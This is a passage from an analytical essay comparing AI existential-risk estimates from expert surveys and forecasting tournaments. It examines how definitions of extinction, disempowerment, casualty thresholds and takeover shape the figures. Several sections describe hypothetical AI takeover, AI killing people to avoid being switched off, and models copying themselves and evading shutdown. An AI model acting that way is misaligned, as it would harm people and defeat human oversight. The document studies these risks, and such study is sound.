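Critics have argued that worried researchers are more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human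 machines, which is a stronger reply. These respondents probably did not take the survey to raise an alarm, so it is unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 5%. This doesn't show how much of the 5% respondents assigned to extinction.

A probability is also a poor measure of what researchers worry about most. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. A researcher could give a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment when asked for a probability and still name false information as their main concern.

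### Surveys with a different event

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, covered a broader outcome. He asked people who work on long-term risks from AI how likely it was that the value of the future would end up drastically lower than it could have been. A future in which everyone survives and lives well by present standards could count, if a far better one had been possible.

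A commenter on Bensinger's results explained why this definition could produce high numbers. People are unlikely to set things up perfectly, and small differences in the setup could have huge effects on the future. Someone who compares the outcome with the best possible future may therefore expect a drastic loss even if AI never harms anyone. The commenter also noted that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions had produced notably lower estimates. But Bensinger surveyed different people as well as asking about a different event, and people who work on a danger usually rate it higher than others do, so the difference can't be attributed to the definition alone.

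In a 2021 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett told researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked which of several scenarios was the likely cause. The answers are conditional probabilities, so they don't show how likely the researchers thought such a catastrophe was.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts used the looser term "catastrophic risks", and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability of disaster. Someone can agree with the statement while believing that the risk is small or that no AI disaster will kill everyone.

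Thresholds can also be much lower than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study conducted in late 2025 with 272 participants. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The paper's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. For 18 of 24 risks, the experts put the probability of such an outcome by 2030 above 10% if governments and companies carried on as usual. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, and a financial loss need not kill anyone. Most disasters of this size would fall under F. A reader who saw only "experts" and "more than 10% chance of catastrophe" could easily mistake this result for the AI Impacts result.

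The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes humanity's downfall (*mänsklighetens undergång*). According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, this meant advanced AI causing human extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. The definition is close to the AI Impacts event but has an earlier deadline. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low, and some said that nobody knew enough to estimate it.

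A survey that copies the AI Impacts phrase can still ask a different question if it adds a condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It asked for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, but told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to prevent most disasters could give a low probability without that assumption and a high one with it.

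Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median among researchers in the 2023 survey was 5%. The added condition is one possible reason for the difference. Others are that people who attend a talk about a book with that title are more likely than most to be worried already, and that more than two years passed between the surveys.

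The answer choices may also have mattered. Kestin and Soares replaced the free numerical answer with seven ranges. The lowest was "under 5%" and the middle one was 40–60%. Respondents who are unsure often choose something near the middle of a scale, which here meant a probability of around 50%. Respondents who put the chance at 4% also had to choose the same range as those who put it at one in a million.

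The talk affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved to a higher range and none to a lower one. Of the 10 who described themselves as experts, none moved up and two moved down. The average increase therefore partly reflects how many newcomers were in the audience. Respondents may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

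### How "disempowerment" disappeared

Grace and colleagues had begun to shorten the phrase "extinction or disempowerment" before journalists saw it. Their table of results gives the full wording, but the caption describes the answers as estimates of the probability "that AI causes human extinction", and the section is headed "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" AI Impacts' own summary, *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things*, uses "human extinction or similar", so readers can at least see that something else was included.

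Most news reports then left out the second half, disempowerment. Scientific American observed that the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, for example, opened by putting the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity" at 5%. That sentence omits disempowerment and also gives the wrong cause for the 5% figure, because the version of the question about failing to control AI had a median of 10%.

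Other reports kept disempowerment but got a statistic wrong. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called 5% the mean prediction, when it was the median and the mean was 16.2%. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* wrote "human extinction or severe disempowerment" but left out "similarly permanent", so readers could not tell that the disempowerment had to be comparable to extinction. It also said that roughly half of respondents saw a "greater than 10%" chance, a phrase from Grace and colleagues' own text. Their chart's caption has "10% or higher", which must be correct. One version of the question had a median of 10%, which would have been impossible if the highest share, 51.4%, had counted only people who answered above 10%.

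Portfolio covered the fourth survey more carefully, warning readers that the latest figures do not give the probability of human extinction, because the question also included a lasting and severe loss of human power.

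## How many deaths make a catastrophe in forecasting tournaments?

Forecasting tournaments and websites usually define a catastrophe by its death toll, because people can count deaths more easily than they can judge whether a loss of control is "similarly permanent and severe", as researchers had to in the AI Impacts surveys. Two forecasters can then answer the same question even if they disagree about how bad life under AI rule would be. But the choice of casualty threshold affects how large the danger from AI looks and whether it looks larger than the danger from nuclear weapons.

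### From 10 million deaths to 5,000 survivors

In the introduction to their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković treated 10 million deaths as enough for a global catastrophe. That was about 0.15% of the people then alive, and fewer than died in the First World War. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference how likely various dangers were to kill at least a million people, at least a billion people (then about 15% of humanity), or everyone before 2100.

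Later forecasters have often defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, adopted this threshold for its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018). Forecasters first estimate the chance that the world's population falls by at least 10% in any five-year period before 2100. They then estimate the chance that, if this happens, an AI failure caused it. In a question that Metaculus added in 2019, they estimate the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, reduces the population by 95% or more. Multiplying the first two answers gives the probability of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives the probability of near-extinction by AI.

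Metaculus defines "near-extinction" as a 95% fall in population, which would leave about 400 million people alive, more than now live in the United States. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 defined extinction much more strictly, as a population below 5,000.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split about evenly between superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, and experts on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the four stages in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) released as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

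1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone could revise their numbers.
3. FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other, and they revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

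Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and wrote more than five million words. FRI offered prizes for good explanations. It also wanted to reward accuracy, but in 2022 it could not know which forecasts about 2100 were right, and it could never reward a correct forecast of human extinction.

FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the actual forecasts. For example, someone who believed that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction could enter 5% and still score well by correctly predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4%.

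Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the method relies on forecasters expecting each other to aim for the truth, which makes the most accurate answer the best guess about what the others will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found some experimental support for this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, where they randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives. Those who tried to predict other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. But the researchers could only make this comparison on questions whose answers became known, so it doesn't show that the method works for events in 2100.

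Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the median forecasts below. The ratios are calculated from them.

| Group | What AI causes | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | more than 10% of humans die within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters | ratio | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
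| AI experts | more than 10% of humans die within five years | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts | ratio | 18 | 4.5 | 4 |

A headline about the tournament could therefore have put the danger from AI this century at 0.38%, 2.13%, 3% or 12%. The highest figure is about 32 times the lowest, partly because different groups answered and partly because the questions specified different numbers of deaths.

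The expert medians come from only 30 people, or 29 for extinction. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, who said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

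Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. When the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group gave a 20% probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

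### What the gap between the two thresholds means

Reducing humanity to 5,000 people by 2100 would require killing more than 10% of it within some five-year period. Every extinction in the tournament is therefore also a catastrophe, so dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the chance of extinction given catastrophe. This is 0.38 ÷ 2.13, or about 18%, for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. These figures imply that an AI catastrophe would have about an 82% chance of leaving at least 5,000 people alive according to superforecasters, and a 75% chance according to experts. The figures are rough because dividing one group median by another does not give the ratio that a typical member of the group believed.

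A ratio of 1 would mean that any AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone. A high ratio means that forecasters expect most such disasters to stop short of extinction. A disaster with 7.4 billion survivors and one with 6,000 would both count as catastrophes without extinction, whether the survivors were rebuilding their own civilisation or living under the AI system that killed everyone else.

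Both groups' ratios fall as the deadline moves later. This makes sense if forecasters think that an AI disaster in the 2020s would involve systems too weak to kill everyone, while systems later in the century could. The figures for 2030 are so small that the exact ratio of 100 probably means little. Karger admits that nobody knows how to elicit reliable forecasts of very improbable events. The experiment in which example odds sharply lowered college graduates' estimates was a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside this tournament. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, but FRI had not tested this.

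The choice of threshold also changes which danger ranks first. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. The first nuclear figure is 54 times the second because people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive even a very large nuclear war. On these forecasts, a government would put nuclear weapons ahead of AI if it wanted to prevent 800 million deaths, but not if it wanted to prevent extinction. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

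Metaculus and the Oxford survey suggest lower ratios than the tournament. Hadshar lists Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for one that kills more than 95% of people, a ratio of 2.1. Part of the gap probably arises because a disaster that leaves millions of people alive can count as near-extinction on Metaculus but not as extinction in the tournament. Metaculus users may also have believed that AI disasters were harder to survive. However, Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* puts the Metaculus figure for an AI catastrophe at 6% in summer 2022 and 15% a year later, so the ratio depends on the date of the forecasts.

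More recent Metaculus figures confirm this. On pages from around October 2024, Metaculus showed a 30% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and a 30% or 37% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. Multiplying these gives a 9% to 11% chance of an AI catastrophe. The chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity was 57% on a copy of the question visible to Metaculus users in December 2024, 22% on a Metaculus page from August 2025, and 30% in September 2025, when 309 people had answered. The implied ratio of all AI catastrophes to those that kill at least 95% of humanity therefore rose from 1.8 to 4.5, then fell to 3.3. No obvious event between August and September 2025 made AI disasters deadlier, so much of the movement is probably noise. The question will not resolve until 2101, and occasional forecasters have little reason to update their answers.

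Combining the September 2025 figure with the earlier ones gives roughly a 3% chance of near-extinction by AI. The tournament experts' figure for extinction is the same, but near-extinction as Metaculus defines it could leave 400 million survivors.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's Oxford survey, the median estimates were a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people and a 5% chance that it would cause extinction, a ratio of 1. For natural pandemics the medians were 5% and 0.05%, a ratio of 100. Respondents seem to have thought a hostile superintelligence would kill either everyone or comparatively few people. The question's reference to superintelligence probably encouraged this view, whereas the tournament asked about AI of any kind, including systems that could cause a terrible accident but not hunt down the survivors. The survey was informal, and two equal medians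 at a round 5% don't prove that every respondent thought a billion deaths would lead to extinction.

### Why forecasters expected survivors

The tournament teams' most common argument against extinction was that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted peoples who do not depend on the rest of civilisation. Either group alone would keep the population above 5,000.

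Other teams argued that AI systems would have no reason to pursue these people. A remote village would pose little or no threat to an AI that killed humans to stop them from switching it off, and one team compared the people there to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate. An AI that wanted raw materials might find it easier to get them from space, and one that wanted to control human affairs might treat people as a resource. Some forecasters also expected armed forces around the world to fight back before an AI had the means to kill everyone.

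These arguments are much weaker against an AI that makes the planet uninhabitable than against one that has to find its victims one by one. One team imagined a system that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined servers that cooled the whole Earth because computers run better in the cold. Isolated groups, such as a tribe in the Amazon, would be no safer from either than anyone else. Teams that gave higher estimates also mentioned weapons that nobody has thought of yet and AI systems that fight each other for resources, killing humans as a side effect.

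The argument from remote populations also doesn't reduce the chance of a catastrophe at the 10% threshold. People in the Sahara make up about 0.02% of humanity. If they were the only survivors, the outcome would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction, even though almost everyone now alive would die in either case. A forecaster could therefore give catastrophe a much higher probability than extinction and still think that an AI catastrophe would probably kill nearly everyone.

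Astral Codex Ten suggests several ways an AI might kill many people but not all. Humans could fight a war against it and win, an AI with no aims of its own could help terrorists build a bioweapon, or an AI could defeat humanity and let the remaining people live. Humans stay in charge in the first two cases and lose power in the third, but the tournament counts all three the same way if enough people die.

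### Were the forecasters accurate?

People with higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower probabilities of disaster. The top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, gave median probabilities of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.088% for extinction. For the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, the medians were 3% and 0.24%. The ratios of catastrophe to extinction are about 21 and 12.5, much higher than for all superforecasters and all AI experts, so the top scorers were more confident that some people would survive a catastrophe.

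Hadshar notes that if reciprocal scores do track long-range accuracy, readers should give these lower estimates more weight. But superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. People who assume others think roughly as they do will score badly if their own view is unusual, even if it is correct.

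By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. An AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

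The superforecasters were closer on green technology. The typical expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the typical superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

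FRI also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The track record is therefore no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse. None of the 38 questions tested how well forecasters judge how many people would survive a disaster.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the danger only to the extent that their low numbers came from expecting slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even assuming AGI, the superforecasters' median was half of what the experts' had been without that assumption, so most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do. FRI closed the forecasts on 31 October 2022,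 a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but when it asked a few participants again in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

### What a death toll leaves out

A casualty threshold works best when a disaster is quick and has an obvious cause. If terrorists killed a billion people with an AI-designed pathogen, one forecaster might attribute the deaths to AI and another to bioweapons. Under the Metaculus wording, which requires an AI "failure-mode", the case might not count, because the model did what its users wanted. One tournament team worried that armed forces might rely on AI for strategic planning without understanding it and end up in a nuclear war. That case would be equally hard to classify. Karger says the organisers spent about six months writing definitions, including three pages on AI. Careful definitions prevent some of these disputes, but after such a war investigators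 would still have to find out what an AI system had contributed, with most of the evidence destroyed.

The five-year window excludes slow disasters, even very large ones. Astral Codex Ten observes that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. Half of humanity could die at an even pace over 50 years without 10% dying in any five-year period. FRI left climate change out of its questions about catastrophe because the effects would be too slow to meet the threshold, according to a passage from FRI's report quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten. If an AI-run economy gradually took the land, water or energy that people need to live, the resulting deaths could also be too slow to count as a catastrophe.

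The tournament counted deaths, while Metaculus measures the fall in population, which births partly offset. The world's population now grows by about 4% every five years, so if a disaster killed 10% of people evenly over five years and births continued as usual, the population would fall by only about 6%. That would roughly meet the tournament's threshold but not the Metaculus one.

The largest omission is an AI takeover in which few people die. This is outcome C in the list of six, and a death toll counts it as zero, the same as a future in which nothing goes wrong. A superforecaster could have thought AI systems would almost certainly seize power by 2100 and still answered 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe. When the forecasting group Samotsvety asked its members about takeover by misaligned AI instead of deaths, their combined answer was 25%.

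Readers can miss this when forecasts of different events appear side by side. Hadshar's table puts the tournament's extinction figures next to Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, which includes outcomes that people survive. It also puts about 14% from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith next to the figures for more than 10% of humanity dying. Carlsmith's figure is the product of four probabilities (65%, 80%, 40% and 65%), and it is the chance that AI systems seek power in ways that cause, for example, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Hadshar gives both definitions in footnotes, but a reader who looked only at the table would think Carlsmith had given about a 14% chance of at least 800 million deaths, when his event does not require anyone to die.

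## Do forecasters agree more when survivable harms are counted?

Forecasters who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone may still agree that it will do severe harm. FRI collected some evidence on this in April and May 2023, in a follow-up to its 2022 tournament (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, released by FRI in March 2024). It recruited two groups of 11 people. The "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. FRI expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

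Over eight weeks the groups argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. The best one was whether evaluators would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. FRI calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

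The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even at the end, the highest figure among the sceptics (2%) was below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

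### A collapse that lasts a million years

FRI defined existential catastrophe much more narrowly than Bostrom or Ord did. It required either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, about 1% of its present size, or the human population stays below one million. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years without a break. FRI would attribute the catastrophe to AI if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

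These thresholds are more precise than the word "permanent", but they exclude most outcomes that people survive. Of the six outcomes listed earlier, the definition includes A (takeover and everyone dies) and the most extreme cases of B (takeover with a minority of survivors). It leaves out a lasting worldwide dictatorship with a working economy, which Ord would count as an unrecoverable dystopia.

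Its treatment of C (takeover with few deaths) is less clear, because FRI did not say whether goods that AI systems produce for themselves count towards the size of the economy. In a separate question about economic growth, FRI excluded production by AI outside human control. If the same rule applied here, a world where AI systems owned and made nearly everything could count as collapsed even if billions of people lived comfortably in it.

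At least two participants changed their forecasts partly because of what the definition covered. One sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3% after noticing, among other things, that a collapse this century would count even if the last people died much later. They then lowered it to 0.2% after working out that an economy below $1 trillion implied that at least 85% of people had died.

The most worried participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, for instance because the AI keeps them alive to trade with distant aliens. This participant tentatively gave such a takeover a 10% chance, and was no more confident than before that humans would stay in charge.

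### What each group was afraid of

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of outcomes, worded so that at most one could happen. It classed six of them as bad. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100.

| Bad outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
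| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population to less than half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of the six | 35% | 7.6% |

"Very low well-being" means that the median country scores below 4 out of 10 when people rate their own lives using the World Happiness Report's method. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, which scored 5.7. Each country counts equally, so misery confined to India and China would not meet the test. The well-being outcomes don't have to be permanent, so the list includes harms that people could fully recover from.

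The concerned group's six medians add up to 23.5%, not 35%, because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. Extinction makes up about two thirds of that 23.5%, but less than 1% of the sceptics' total. The sceptics were mostly worried about very low well-being, which they considered about twice as likely as the concerned group did. FRI's example of how people might use AI to cause it was a global surveillance state.

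The concerned group was also more hopeful, giving a 38% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would be in use and median well-being would be above 8 out of 10, compared with 13.5% from the sceptics. The sceptics put more weight on futures where well-being stays between 4 and 8 (25.5%), or where people develop powerful AI but do not widely deploy it (20.4%).

FRI's wider list adds survivable suffering to extinction, but losing control to AI is not in itself one of the six bad outcomes. If AI systems took over and people went on living contented lives, with well-being above 8, the result would belong in the survey's best category.

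### Separating the list from the deadline

FRI's abstract contrasts the forecasts of 20% and 0.12% with forecasts of 40% and 30% that any of the six bad outcomes will happen in the next 1,000 years. A newsletter from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), said that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in that time. That is accurate only if "catastrophe" includes a period of misery in which few people die.

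FRI changed the deadline as well as the list of outcomes, so the groups may not have disagreed mainly about what to count. The 1,000-year period is about 13 times as long as the period from 2023 to 2100. Other forecasts by the same people help to separate the effects of the two changes. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

| Event | Deadline | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
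|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Whether forecasters agree more when survivable harms are counted depends on how agreement is measured. For forecasts to 2100, moving from existential catastrophe to the wider list cuts the ratio between the groups from 167 to 4.6, but increases the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. The ratio also overstates the agreement, because the sceptics' forecast is now 7.6%, and even a forecast of 100% would be only 13 times as high. Keeping the wider list and moving the deadline to 3023 reduces both the ratio and the gap.

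The longer deadline mainly raises the sceptics' estimate. They gave a 12% chance of a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 and 20% between 2200 and 3023, while the concerned group gave 3% and 1%. Adding up the medians for the three periods gives 39.6% for the sceptics and 39% for the concerned group, so the two groups appear to agree almost exactly. FRI instead subtracted each group's median chance of no bad outcome from 100%, which gives 30% and 40%. The remaining difference therefore depends too much on the method of calculation to mean much.

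The survey had no question about the probability of extinction or existential catastrophe alone over 1,000 years. A longer deadline might have closed much of the gap between forecasters, even if the list of outcomes had stayed the same. One sceptic said on a call that their view of existential risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, the forecasts for the deaths of more than 60% of people also show that the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive. The sceptics thought this event was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group thought it was only 1.6 times as likely. One concerned participant argued that AI systems misaligned enough to kill 60% of people would probably not care about sparing the rest. One sceptic answered, as some tournament teams had,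 that an AI would have no reason to hunt down every survivor.

Another concerned participant suggested that sceptics tended to list the steps that would lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the steps needed for survival. In an invented example, if extinction requires four steps with a 30% chance each, its probability is 0.8%. If survival requires four steps with an 80% chance each, its probability is 41%, which leaves 59% for extinction. A sceptic who no longer requires the AI to kill everyone, or the damage to be irreversible, can drop two of the four steps, which raises the probability to 9%. This may be why the sceptics' forecasts rose so steeply when FRI counted outcomes that people survive.

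The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a commenter on FRI's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' list of the best arguments for concern left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

FRI's choice of participants could also explain some of the apparent agreement. It selected them because they disagreed strongly about extinction or existential catastrophe, so they were likely to disagree less about almost any other question, even one unrelated to survivable harms. To find out how much the wider list matters, FRI would need to ask both questions of people it had not selected for their answers to either.

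The medians come from at most 11 people per group, and fewer for some outcomes. The forecasts also require predicting technological change over long periods, and Rosenberg and colleagues admit there is "no evidence that anyone can do this well". The answers could change a lot with more thought. When concerned participants spent about 10 minutes on a question about escalating AI disasters before 2030, they treated such disasters as a reason for much more alarm, but when they spent about an hour on it, the median participant treated them as a reason for less alarm.

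### When AI becomes the main force in the world

FRI came closest to asking about loss of control in a question that did not require any deaths. It asked participants when, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three sceptics answered "Never", which FRI takes to mean that they thought displacement was less than 50% likely.

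The sceptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and displacement. They thought that many important tasks would still require people, that AI would take longer to master physical work than mental work, and that high costs or political decisions might limit its use.

If "Never" means less than 50%, a date presumably marks the year by which a participant thought displacement more likely than not. Someone who held all of the concerned group's medians would then give at least a 50% chance of displacement by 2045, but only a 35% chance of any of the six bad outcomes by 2100. They must therefore give at least a 15% chance that AI displaces humans without any of those outcomes happening. This person could honestly give their p(doom) as 20%, 35% or more than 50%, depending on whether they took it to mean existential catastrophe, any of the six bad outcomes or displacement.

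Someone with the sceptics' medians could give an even wider range of answers, from 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 to at least 50% for displacement by 2450. That person would also have to give at least a 20% chance that AI displaces humans and none of the bad outcomes happens by 3023.

Displacement is broader than AI takeover because people could hand over power willingly. Some participants did not think displacement was necessarily bad. Some sceptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which would not fit FRI's questions cleanly. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad. They don't say which question they mean, but it is probably the one about displacement.

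## How do researchers separate AI takeover from human death?

FRI's question about displacement did not specify how many people would be alive afterwards. A few researchers have given separate probabilities for takeover and death. The most detailed example is Paul Christiano's April 2023 post, which gives a 22% probability of AI takeover, a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% probability of an irreversibly damaged future. He built each figure from smaller probabilities, which show roughly how likely he thinks people are to survive a takeover.

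### How Christiano's numbers fit together

Christiano counts as a takeover any outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. He says such a world might not even be terrible, although he expects it to be pretty bad on average. He puts the probability of a takeover at 22%. This combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over with a 7% chance that those systems don't take over but build even smarter ones, and a takeover follows some time later.

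Christiano's 20% also combines an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover with a 9% chance that they die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism. The ten years begin when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. His 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without one, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future during very fast technological change. His examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

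The three totals overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. A takeover that quickly kills most people counts towards all three. The table divides the same beliefs into five futures that don't overlap. The 11% in the second row and the 54% in the last are what remains after subtracting his other figures.

| Future | Probability | Part of the 22% (takeover)? | Part of the 20% (most die)? | Part of the 46% (damaged future)? |
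|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die within ten years | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes over and most people do not die within ten years | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| No takeover and most people live, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |

Most people are still alive after ten years in the second and fourth rows, which together make up 26 of the 46 percentage points. Christiano therefore thinks that if humanity ruins its future, most people will probably survive the first decade. Among the six outcomes listed earlier, the first row corresponds to A or B (takeovers that kill everyone or most people), the second mainly to C (takeover with few deaths) and the fourth to E (gradual loss of control or permanent dystopia). The third row falls under F (everything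 else) because D only covers disasters that kill up to half of humanity.

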